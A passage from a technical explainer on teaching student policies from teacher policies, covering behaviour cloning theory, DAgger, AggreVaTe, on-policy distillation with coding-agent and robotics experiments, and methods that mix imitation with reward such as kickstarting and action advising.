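Here n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose between. The horizon does not appear. With an R of 1, a million candidate policies and a δ of 0.05, 1,400 recordings guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, whether the attempts take 50 steps or 500. (A neural network can express infinitely many policies, and a version of the result covers that case.)

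The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the student and the teacher first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. The lost return is at most that chance times R. Minimising the log loss finds the policy that makes the whole recorded attempts most probable. With more recordings, the chance of any disagreement falls at a rate that doesn't depend on H.

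The 1 per cent example is still correct, but it assumes a fixed error rate. A recording of 100 steps contains twice as many state-action pairs as one of 50, and a student that uses the same network at every step can learn from all of them. If its error rate falls to 0.5 per cent as a result, it loses about 22 points out of 100, the same share as the 11 out of 50 it would lose over 50 steps at 1 per cent.

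Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method improves on this for every set of policies. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where every step can earn a reward. In this problem, even a student that can question its teacher at every step still has a gap proportional to H/n.

Distillation often violates the conditions behind these results. The most important is realizability, which means that the student can represent the teacher's policy. If even the best available student errs in 1 per cent of the teacher's states, more recordings cannot reduce that figure, and the older bound with its factor of H applies again. The results also require the same parameters to serve all steps, a condition language models meet because one network writes every turn. With a separate policy for each step, the number of candidate policies grows with the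 horizon, and interactive training keeps its advantage.

Extra recordings help less when the teacher is inconsistent. A language model at an ordinary temperature varies its actions, and the gap then shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. In the worst case, interaction does not remove this difficulty either.

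In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the students the same network design as the teachers, so realizability held. They also scaled the rewards so that longer attempts could not earn more. The gap between student and teacher did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex policy.

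Asking the teacher can still help with some problems. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake in the first. A student with only recordings has to learn the rule, while a student that can ask questions only needs to learn the correction. Similarly, a coding agent might have obscure reasons for opening one file before another, but the right response to an irrelevant file is always to search again.

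Interaction can also have an advantage over recordings when the teacher's actions are noisy. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), if the noise is of a known kind, the number of recordings a student needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, while the number of interactive attempts grows only polynomially. Standard on-policy distillation still failed at high noise levels in the experiments the survey covers.

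### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument holds only if the student matches the teacher's action exactly in most attempts. A student that controls a robot arm never does this, because its commands are always slightly off. In such tasks, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon H, as Cᴴ for some C above 1, even if the teacher and the environment are well behaved. With a C of 1.1, an error grows about 117-fold over 50 steps and almost 14,000-fold over 100.

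Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common robotics practices prevent this growth without the learner having to ask the teacher anything. Both depend on stability, which means that the effects of a small disturbance fade over time.

Some environments are stable by themselves, for instance because a low-level controller always pulls a robot arm towards the commanded position. In these environments, the student can predict several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state in between. This is called action chunking, and it works because an imperfect student that reacts often can amplify errors that would otherwise fade.

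If the system is stable only under the teacher's control, the trainer can add random noise to the teacher's actions while recording. The noise pushes the teacher slightly off its path, and the recording shows how it returns. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise worked about as well as methods with repeated rounds of feedback. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than added noise, partly because poorly trained students reached unhelpful states.

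Another common practice is to divide each action's range into bins so that a network designed for language can predict the actions. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the effect of the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy changes smoothly between similar states. Fixed bins tend to preserve this smoothness, but groupings that a network learns from data can lead to large losses even when their errors on the teacher's recordings are small.

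### Students that cannot represent their teacher

A small student may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is sometimes enough for the student to represent the teacher's value function. This function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher takes over afterwards. It can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a teacher may choose between two repairs in a complicated way even though both have the same value.

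Their algorithm, OVI, never observes a reward. It trains the student's policy for the first step, then the second, and so on. At each step it collects states that the student reaches, asks the teacher for its action in each of them, and alternates between two moves:

1. Among all the value functions the student can represent, find the one that makes the teacher's actions look most superior to the student's.
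2. Shift the student's policy towards the actions that this function rates highly.

Because the true value function is among the candidates, the student must earn almost the same return as the teacher once no candidate shows a sizeable advantage for the teacher.

Viano and colleagues prove that recordings alone cannot achieve this. Even with two candidate value functions, a student without access to the teacher may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. Knowing the reward function instead of the value function is not enough, even with interaction.

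They tested a simplified version of OVI on four small control tasks. The teacher's network had 64 units in each hidden layer, and the students' networks had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger worked well with 64 units but got worse as the students shrank, while OVI performed best at every size. Asking the teacher for actions therefore did not make up for the students' lack of capacity. It is unclear whether OVI would work for language models, since the number of questions needed for its guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon.

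### DAgger and AggreVaTe

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in 2011. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a mixing probability β, often 1 in the first round.
2. Run attempts in which, at each step, the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise.
3. In every state along the way, ask the teacher what it would do, even if the student is the one acting.
4. Add these pairs of states and teacher's actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
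5. Retrain the student on the whole collection with the behaviour-cloning loss.
6. Lower β and start again.

Suppose the student edits the wrong file. Its teacher never does this, so the teacher's recordings don't show what to do next. Under DAgger, the teacher looks at the damaged project and answers that it would revert the edit. DAgger adds this answer to the training set even if the student goes on editing. Over several rounds, the training set comes to include the student's typical mistakes and the teacher's responses to them.

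How much this helps depends on whether the teacher can repair the damage. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter μ as the most that a single wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max over s and a of [Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, a)]

DAgger's classical guarantee bounds the gap at roughly μ · H · ln|Π| / n. If every productive step earns a point and a bad edit takes two steps to undo, μ is 3 and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. If one command can destroy the project at the start of a 100-step attempt, μ is 100 and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Software repair is a favourable case because version control makes most edits reversible.

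DAgger treats all departures from the teacher's action alike. Reopening a file wastes one step and deleting a failing test may ruin the repair, but each counts as one mismatch. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2014, accounts for how much each mistake harms the outcome. The student acts up to a random step and tries an action there, then the teacher completes the attempt. The resulting return estimates that action's value, and the student learns to choose actions with high values.

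Earlier theory showed only that AggreVaTe is no worse than DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a case where AggreVaTe needs far fewer attempts because the values are simple and the teacher's choices are complicated. However, the teacher must finish a whole attempt for each value estimate, and the trainer must be able to measure the return.

### On-policy distillation

If a language-model teacher discloses its token probabilities, the student can learn from those instead of from the teacher's chosen actions. In on-policy distillation, the student works through a task, the teacher reads the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the student's own attempts and summed over the states in them. In one state it is

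KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σₐ π_student(a | s) · ln [π_student(a | s) / π_teacher(a | s)]

Take the state in which the full test suite has just exposed a bad patch:

| Action | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| Read the failing test | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| Keep editing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

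The divergence comes from the student's tendency to keep editing. Many trainers simplify the calculation by scoring only the action the student took, using ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). Editing scores −1.39, reverting +0.34 and reading the test +0.69. Training makes actions with negative scores less likely and those with positive scores more likely. This is much like reinforcement learning, except that the teacher supplies a score for every token.

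Unlike behaviour cloning, reverse KL lets a student with limited capacity concentrate on one thing that the teacher does. Suppose a teacher reverts bad patches half the time and repairs them in place the other half, and a small student can master only one of these. The behaviour-cloning loss grows without limit as the student's probability for the other action approaches zero. Under reverse KL, a student that always reverts has a loss of only ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69.

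*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies students that cannot represent the whole teacher. It proves that common training procedures, including ones modelled on DAgger, can get stuck because they judge each candidate student in states that earlier students reached. Suppose the current student often deletes tests, while a much better candidate never deletes them but would act badly if they were already gone. The better candidate looks worse when judged in the states the current student reaches, so the trainer may keep the current student indefinitely.

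They correct this by giving less weight to states that the candidate would rarely reach. If the current student reaches a state in 50 per cent of attempts and the candidate would reach it in 1 per cent, the state gets a weight of 0.02 when the trainer judges the candidate. They cap each weight at 1 so that rare states cannot dominate the result.

Liu and colleagues also find that if the teacher discloses the probability it gives to every possible action, suitable algorithms achieve equally good guarantees from the teacher's recordings and from the student's attempts. If the teacher discloses only the probability of the action taken, recordings can still do about as well, but learning from the student's attempts may require far more data. For example, if there are 1,000 possible commands and the student tries one that the teacher gives a probability of 0.001, the student still doesn't know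 which of the others the teacher prefers, whereas the teacher's recordings would show this. These results assume that the teacher gives a nonzero probability to every action the student might take.

The methods therefore differ in the access they need. Behaviour cloning needs only recordings, so it works even if the teacher no longer exists. DAgger needs a teacher that answers on request, but the answers can be plain text, so a closed model can serve as the teacher. AggreVaTe needs a teacher that can take over an attempt. On-policy distillation needs token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models. All except behaviour cloning also need an environment where the student can act during training.

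### Comparing the methods on software repair

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on coding agents. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, all working in OpenHands. Li and colleagues trained the students on 2,338 issues from SWE-Gym and kept 100 others for testing. They also tested on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 34 Matplotlib tasks that would not build. Their spot checks suggest that omitting them changes the resolve rates by less than one point.

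DAgger training ran for five rounds of 512 attempts. The teacher chose all the actions in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent after that, so the student never chose more than about 40 per cent. The teacher answered at every turn, even when the student chose the action, so an attempt required about as many teacher responses as an ordinary recording of the same length. The extra work was running the student and retraining it between rounds.

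A second version collected attempts as AggreVaTe does, with the student taking up to 40 turns and the teacher finishing each one. Unlike the original AggreVaTe, it trained the student on the teacher's actions and did not estimate their values.

| Training method | 4B, held-out SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
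| Reinforcement learning | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Recordings | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style attempts | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

Training on recordings produced most of the improvement. It raised the 8B student's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 15.7 points, and DAgger added another 6.4. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation was modest, at 3.6 points or about 17 tasks, but DAgger came first with both students on both sets of tasks.

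The comparison with recordings is not entirely fair. Li and colleagues kept only recordings that passed the tests, which left 684. For DAgger, they kept any of the 2,560 attempts that ended in a valid submission. The previous section showed that coding students can benefit from additional recordings even if the patches are wrong, so part of DAgger's lead may come from the looser filter. Training a student on all of the teacher's valid submissions would have separated the effect of the filter from the effect of DAgger itself. The comparison with on-policy distillation is fairer because both methods used the same filter, number of attempts and training settings.

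The reinforcement-learning figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that student trained on a subset of only 293 issues, with eight attempts at each issue in every pass. Li and colleagues chose issues of moderate difficulty because the method learns from differences between successful and failed attempts at the same issue. They left reinforcement learning out of their comparison of how performance grows with training data.

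In that comparison, which used the 4B student and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, DAgger reached 20 per cent after about 3,000 training samples and on-policy distillation reached 13 per cent. A weak student working alone often gets into states it can't recover from early on, and the teacher then has to comment on attempts that have already failed. DAgger later rose to 26 per cent, whereas training on recordings peaked at 20 per cent and then fell to 19.

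Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL between student and teacher on the student's own attempts. When the student trained on recordings, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this if continued training on the recordings led the student into states the recordings did not cover.

They had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures. Among submitted patches that did not resolve the issue, 20.3 per cent had syntax or runtime errors after training on recordings (roughly 71 patches), compared with 15.9 per cent after DAgger (roughly 52). The paper reports that repetitive loops caused 44.3 per cent of the attempts without a submission after on-policy distillation, but there were only about seven such attempts.

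### Letting the teacher finish the attempt

Lauffer and colleagues had tried a related method a few months earlier. The student starts an attempt, and the teacher takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns, and the harness converts the history to the teacher's usual format. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the teacher found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

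Because the teacher finishes the attempt, the trainer can run the tests and keep only the successes. This filtering is harder under standard DAgger, since most of the teacher's answers are never carried out. Lauffer and colleagues trained only on the teacher's turns and used the student's turns as context. They also removed attempts in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row, because such loops harmed the student even if the final patch passed. The method has no guarantee like DAgger's, because the states after the switch again result from the teacher's actions.

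Lauffer and colleagues tested students with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had already trained on recordings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compared with further training on complete teacher recordings, the new method raised resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified by 14 and 13 per cent in relative terms, to 20.8 and 40.0 per cent, so the gains were only a few percentage points. An existing 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5,016 recordings scored 36.4 per cent in their tests, but its developers had reported 40.2 per cent.

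Li and colleagues' AggreVaTe-style version is close to this method and did slightly worse than DAgger in their experiment. But it did not filter by test results, so the two studies don't show which approach is better when tests are available.

### A robot that loses sight of the puck

The clearest gain from asking the teacher comes from a study of robot control rather than language models. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) simulated a robot arm that defends a goal in air hockey while its view of the puck cuts out for up to 400 milliseconds. The teacher, trained by reinforcement learning, saved 99.6 per cent of shots when its view was uninterrupted. The students were small networks trained on 20,000 recorded episodes to predict the teacher's commands.

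One student trained on these recordings saved only 67.1 per cent of shots, even with an uninterrupted view. In a separate run, Fan and Obst had measured how far a student's experience was from the nearest example in the recordings. The 95th-percentile distance was 16.8 times as large with the student in control as with the teacher in control.

They then ran one round of DAgger. Students played another 20,000 episodes, while the teacher received the same observations and output the action it would have taken at each step. New students trained on both sets of episodes. The student with the same design and random seed as before now saved 98.7 per cent of shots. It had twice as many episodes to learn from, and Fan and Obst did not test the effect of adding another 20,000 teacher recordings instead. But the first 20,000 already covered the teacher's play extensively, so the new states probably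 mattered more than the extra quantity.

The same correction could not help a student without the necessary memory. In the main experiment, students that saw only the current observation saved 44.4 per cent of shots during a 400-millisecond interruption, while students with a simple memory saved about 98 per cent, as the teacher did. The memoryless students could not represent a policy that depends on where the puck was before it disappeared.

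### A teacher in unfamiliar states

Unlike training on recordings, interactive training assumes that the teacher is competent in states it would never have reached by itself. For example, a coding agent that always finds the right file may have little experience with a project that someone else has half broken.

*Less is More* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems by having a teacher continue solutions that a student had started.

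| Length of the student's beginning | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.30% |
| 100 tokens | 62.70% |
| 300 tokens | 51.75% |

The student alone scored 50.95 per cent, so after 300 tokens the teacher had lost nearly all its advantage. In principle, the teacher could have noticed the error and started again, since any step in a written solution can be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when the text is unfamiliar, the teacher goes back to simply continuing what it reads.

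Zhou and colleagues therefore trained only on the first 100 or so tokens of each attempt. In their main comparisons on mathematics, this matched or beat on-policy distillation with complete attempts for every pair of models, and a training step took 8 seconds instead of 194. One student started at 73.8 per cent and fell to 5.4 per cent with complete attempts, but reached 75.15 per cent with short ones. When they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, complete attempts were slightly better for one of two pairs. The approach may suit coding agents less well, because many of their mistakes happen late in an attempt.

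*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) describes another option, in which the untrained student writes all of its attempts once and the trainer reuses them throughout. This often worked better than collecting new attempts as the student changed. When the student and teacher were poorly matched, the new attempts moved further from what the teacher would write as they got longer. DAgger may have benefited from something similar in Li and colleagues' experiment, since the teacher took most of the turns, which kept the attempts in situations fairly familiar to it.

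A teacher can give useful corrections on problems it can't solve. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher with additional training helped its students even on a set of problems it always got wrong, while a teacher made by the same recipe as the student did not help even on problems it always got right. A teacher's usefulness depends on whether its probabilities move the student in a better direction, which its final score does not measure directly.

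*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a more direct measure. The trainer grades the student's attempts and checks whether the teacher gives higher probabilities to tokens in correct attempts than to tokens in incorrect ones. This comparison predicted how training would go, but the teacher's own ability did not, and the strongest teacher in the study was the least effective.

A trainer can adapt Zhou and colleagues' test for a coding agent whose teacher doesn't share its probabilities. The trainer stops some of the student's attempts after 10, 20 or 30 turns, lets the teacher finish them, and compares how often the teacher resolves the issue with how often it does so from the start. If the teacher resolves 50 per cent of issues from the start, 45 per cent after 20 student turns and 15 per cent after 30, its answers late in an attempt are probably poor training data.

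### Choosing a method

Recordings are usually a sensible starting point because they are simpler to collect and produced about 70 per cent of the total gain in Li and colleagues' experiment. Asking the teacher about the student's own states is most useful once the student can complete attempts but keeps failing in ways the recordings don't cover.

| What the trainer has | Suitable method | What has to be true |
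|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings and no access to the teacher | Behaviour cloning with log loss | The student can represent the teacher's policy, and the recordings include recoveries |
| Continuous actions and an environment that is stable by itself | Recordings, with a student that predicts several actions at once | Small disturbances fade without correction |
| Continuous actions and a teacher that can make new recordings | Random noise in the teacher's actions during recording | The teacher reliably returns to its path |
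| A teacher that answers questions in text | DAgger, with a large share of teacher turns at first | The teacher can repair the student's mistakes |
| A teacher that can take over, and tests for the result | Attempts that the student starts and the teacher finishes, with outcome filtering | The teacher can still rescue enough attempts |
| Token probabilities and a student that usually completes its attempts | On-policy distillation | The teacher favours the student's correct attempts over its incorrect ones |
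| Token probabilities, but a teacher that gets lost in long student attempts | On-policy distillation on the first part of each attempt | Early choices largely decide the outcome |
| A small control task and a student much smaller than its teacher | OVI | The student can represent the teacher's value function |

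## Adding reward so that the student can pass its teacher

Behaviour cloning, DAgger and on-policy distillation all train the student to agree with its teacher. Once the two agree completely, these methods cannot improve the student further, even if the teacher's choices are poor.

Suppose a coding agent has found the line where a program crashes. It can patch the symptom, which passes the tests 50 per cent of the time, or trace the cause, which passes 90 per cent of the time. The teacher patches the symptom with probability 0.8 and traces the cause with probability 0.2, so its expected return is 0.58. A student that copies these probabilities has the lowest possible behaviour-cloning loss, about 0.50. If the student began tracing the cause 90 per cent of the time, its return would rise to 0.86, but its loss would rise to 1.86, so training would reverse the change. Sampling from the copying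 student at a low temperature would reduce its return to 0.50, because it would always patch the symptom.

In reinforcement learning, the student compares the return from each action with the return it expected, and learns to favor actions that do better. If it expects a return of 0.58, and on average tracing the cause returns 0.32 more than that while patching the symptom returns 0.08 less, training makes tracing more likely, regardless of which the teacher prefers. But the student has to try an action before it can learn from the result. If it had copied a teacher that traces the cause once in 1,000 cases, it would need about 1,000 visits to this state to try tracing once.

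### How much weight to give the teacher

The trainer can combine the two signals in one loss:

total loss = reward loss + λ · H(teacher, student)

Here the reward loss is the negative expected return. H is the cross-entropy, which is the behaviour-cloning loss averaged over the teacher's probabilities. It differs from the KL divergence between teacher and student only by a term the student cannot change, so training on either has the same effect. The weight λ sets how much the teacher matters.

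If p is the student's probability of tracing the cause, the total loss is lowest when

0.4 · p · (1 − p) = λ · (p − 0.2)

The 0.4 is the difference in return between the two actions, and the 0.2 is the teacher's probability of tracing. Solving for p gives these results:

| λ | Student's probability of tracing the cause | Student's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
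| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The student stays close to the teacher however long it trains if λ is fixed at a high value. Lowering λ during training shifts the student's behavior down the rows of the table, and it ends up choosing the better action.

A student with a λ of zero from the start would also end up there if it reached this state often enough to learn. Suppose finding the crash takes six correct commands in a row, each chosen from five. A student that acts at random finds it once in 15,625 attempts on average, while one that has copied a teacher with 90 per cent accuracy at each step finds it in 53 per cent of attempts. The teacher is therefore most useful for bringing the student to states where it can discover something better.

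### Imitation first, then reward

The simplest way to combine imitation with reward is to train the student to imitate its teacher until it is competent, then switch to training it on reward. Builders of coding agents usually do this.

However, switching from imitation to reward can destroy what the student has learned. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) compared imitation, reward, and a gradual change from imitation to reward in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their teacher was a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on cybersecurity data, that defended a simulated company network against an intruder. The student was a small conventional neural network with 64,910 parameters.

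One student copied the teacher for 240 episodes and then stopped learning. Another learned only from reward, using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A third started with the teacher's guidance, which the researchers gradually withdrew until only the reward was left. The student that only imitated did best over 2,000 episodes and roughly matched its teacher. The third student began about as well, then got steadily worse until it was no better than the one that learned only from reward.

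A training problem seems more likely than Tholl and colleagues' suggestion that the reward favours a different policy from the teacher's. They scored all the agents by that same reward, and the teacher's policy earned more of it. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, and it makes actions that do better than predicted more likely. If the predictions are wrong, training can make good actions less likely.

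The researchers tried seven remedies. Giving the critic extra training, starting with a critic that had already trained for 10,000 episodes, and making the critic learn more from the teacher's actions did not change the decline. Withdrawing the teacher more slowly or adjusting the learning rates only delayed it. Freezing the critic caused a sharp drop. The most informative remedy was to train the student on the teacher's probabilities for all actions instead of its single recommendation. This student was worse at first and did better after the switch, but never reached the teacher's level. Learning which alternatives were reasonable before exploring them may have helped the student.

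These tests ended after 2,000 episodes, which may have been too early to see a student overtake its teacher. When Tholl and colleagues trained the reward-only student for 50,000 episodes, its average sometimes rose above the imitating student's after episode 23,000, but didn't stay there. On one of nine other simulated networks, the reward-only student took only about 700 episodes to overtake the imitator, which could not improve further because it had stopped learning.

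### Imitation and reward together

Kickstarting avoids a sudden switch by using both signals from the beginning. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with the combined loss above. The student acts, and in each state it reaches, the teacher supplies its probabilities for the possible actions. Unlike in DAgger, the student also learns from the rewards it earns. The reward loss includes an entropy bonus, a small bonus for varied behaviour that encourages the student to explore beyond the teacher's suggestions.

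Schmitt and colleagues tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual worlds, such as finding a goal in a maze. They scaled scores so that 100 meant human performance on every task. The teacher was a small network that had reached 39.7 after 10 billion frames of experience. The student was a much larger network that could reach 51.9 without help.

| Weight on the teacher | Student's score after 1 billion frames | Student's score after 10 billion frames |
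|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Falls from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Falls from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion frames, every student with a teacher was far ahead of the student without one. With a constant weight, the student then improved by barely a point over the next 9 billion frames, because the weak teacher kept it more than 10 points below what it could have reached alone. With a weight that fell quickly, the student passed both its teacher and the student without one. When the weight fell too slowly, from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames, the student finished slightly below the one without a teacher, even though it had trained without the teacher's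 influence for the last 6 billion.

The right schedule is hard to guess, so Schmitt and colleagues also tried setting it automatically with population-based training. Many students train in parallel, and each one regularly compares itself with another chosen at random. If the other is clearly better, the student copies its network weights and settings, including λ. Small random changes to the settings allow the search to try new values. In the best student, λ had fallen almost to zero after 2 billion frames.

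As in the mountain car experiment, the savings depend on already having a teacher. The automatically adjusted student reached a score of 50 after 5.3 billion frames, while a student without a teacher took 8.1 billion. That saved 2.8 billion frames, but training the teacher had taken 10 billion. Schmitt and colleagues had in mind researchers who keep trying new designs and already have older agents.

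The gains were larger with a separate expert for each task. The student scored 73.8, and it reached a score of 50 almost ten times as fast as a student without teachers. In one game of laser tag, the student had to find and tag a single opponent in a maze, and rewards were so rare that even the expert for this game had learned nothing. The student still mastered it, because another expert had learned a version with three opponents, where rewards came more often. The weight on the incompetent expert quickly fell to zero. A student trained to match the experts without any reward did clearly worse, and fell further behind as training went on.

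A fixed weight can work if the teacher is very good. In *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with an arm to find a coloured cube, pick it up, find a basket and drop the cube in. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it received the exact positions of the objects in view. The student had only a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's motor sensors and a written instruction.

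At the start of each training episode, the program chose at random whether the teacher or the student would act throughout. The teacher's episodes included later stages of the task that the student could not yet reach, while the student's episodes included situations that the teacher would have avoided. The student learned from both kinds of episode, using the reward and a fixed-weight measure of its divergence from the teacher. To keep the student exploring, the researchers kept the teacher's preferred action but set the spread of its choices around that action to a fixed value.

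| Training method | Success on the real robot | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reward | 78.3% | 43.8 seconds |
| Imitation only | 50.0% | 61.2 seconds |
| Reward only | Never learned the task in simulation | – |
| Human with a joystick | 75.0% | 65.5 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues trained each student three times and tested each result in 20 real attempts. The success rates of the imitation-only students had a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the students that also had reward. Reward therefore made training more dependable, but the size of the average gain is uncertain. The study doesn't show that the student passed its teacher, which had better information. Reward may instead have helped the student find behaviour that worked with a camera and that the teacher never needed to demonstrate.

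### Letting the student decide when to follow

A trainer can also offer the teacher's choices as suggestions instead of including them in the loss. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011) introduced Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), in which a program first condenses demonstrations from a person or an existing program into a short list of rules. The student then learns from reward and can draw on the rules.

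The test was a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. A person demonstrated 20 rounds in less than three minutes, and four rules were enough to predict 87 per cent of that person's choices. Taylor and colleagues compared three ways of using the rules:

| Method | How the student uses the rules | Training needed to keep the ball for 14 seconds | Final average |
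|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | – | 13.5 hours | 14.3 seconds |
| Value bonus | It adds a constant to the estimated value of the suggested action | 10.1 hours | 15.1 seconds |
| Extra action | It can choose "follow the rules" as one more action | 8.6 hours | 16.0 seconds |
| Probabilistic policy reuse | It follows the rules with a probability that shrinks over time | 7.9 hours | 15.2 seconds |

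The extra action gives the student the most direct choice over whether to follow the rules. After 100 rounds in which it has to follow them, the student estimates the value of doing so in each state, just as it does for passing or holding. It can learn to follow the rules when an opponent is close and ignore them otherwise. If it always chose to follow them, though, it would only mimic the teacher.

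All four students, including the one without demonstrations, kept the ball longer than the teacher, who averaged about 10.4 seconds. The demonstrations therefore mainly saved time in this exercise. Only the extra action produced a statistically significant improvement in the final average.

Taylor and colleagues also deliberately made a teacher worse, by running the game at five times its normal speed or by forbidding long passes. The teacher's average fell from 10.5 seconds to 4.3 and 5.2. Students that learned from these demonstrations with probabilistic policy reuse improved more slowly, but still reached 16.0 seconds, compared with 15.7 for students of the original teacher. The bad teacher did not limit their final performance because the probability of following the rules shrank towards zero.

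Choosing how fast to shrink this probability is as hard as choosing the schedule for λ. Banerjee, Vittanala and Taylor (2019), in *Team learning from human demonstration with coordination confidence*, describe a temporary drop in performance if the student has to rely on its own estimates too soon. If the probability shrinks too slowly, the teacher's mistakes keep lowering the score of a student that has already learned better actions.

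A later variant called DRoP (dynamic reuse of prior) replaces the schedule with two running estimates of confidence for each state, one in the teacher's rules and one in the student's own values. Both change with the rewards that follow. After scaling them to lie between −1 and 1, the student follows the rules with probability

(tanh(c_rules) + 1) / (tanh(c_rules) + tanh(c_own) + 2)

A student with full confidence in the rules and none yet in itself follows the rules 64 per cent of the time. With full confidence in itself and none in the rules, it still follows them 36 per cent of the time. The rules lose most of their influence only if bad results lower the student's confidence in them below zero.

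### Advice on a budget

In action advising, the teacher watches the student practise and occasionally tells it what to do. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, asked how a teacher should use a limited number of suggestions. Advice matters little in states where every action leads to a similar return, so they measured a state's importance by the gap between the teacher's estimates for its best and worst actions:

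I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the best action in one state is worth 400 points and the worst is worth 100, the state's importance is 300. In another state where they are worth 400 and 390, the importance is only 10, so the teacher should save its advice.

Torrey and Taylor tested four strategies in the arcade game Pac-Man. Over the student's 1,000 practice games, the teacher could give 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. It could use them all at the start, save them for important states, or use them only when the student announced a wrong move in an important state. If the student made no announcements, the teacher could try to predict its mistakes from its past behaviour. Correcting announced mistakes generally worked best, and correcting predicted mistakes usually came second.

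The students treated advice as lucky exploration. They took the suggested action, observed the reward and updated their own estimates as usual, so a weak teacher could not permanently limit their performance. In one test, the teacher's description of the game limited the teacher to about 2,600 points, while the student's description allowed the student about 3,800. Advice that corrected the student's mistakes still sped up its learning, and the student then overtook its teacher. Advice at the start or in important states made no significant difference, probably because the student did not need much of it.

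In all these strategies the teacher decides when to give advice, but the student can also ask for it. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes versions in which the student starts the exchange, alone or jointly with the teacher. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), the student chooses between exploring, asking for advice and reusing advice it received earlier. Reusing advice helps because an action's results vary by chance, so the student may need to try the action more than once to learn its value.

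### Learning to use a teacher from reward alone

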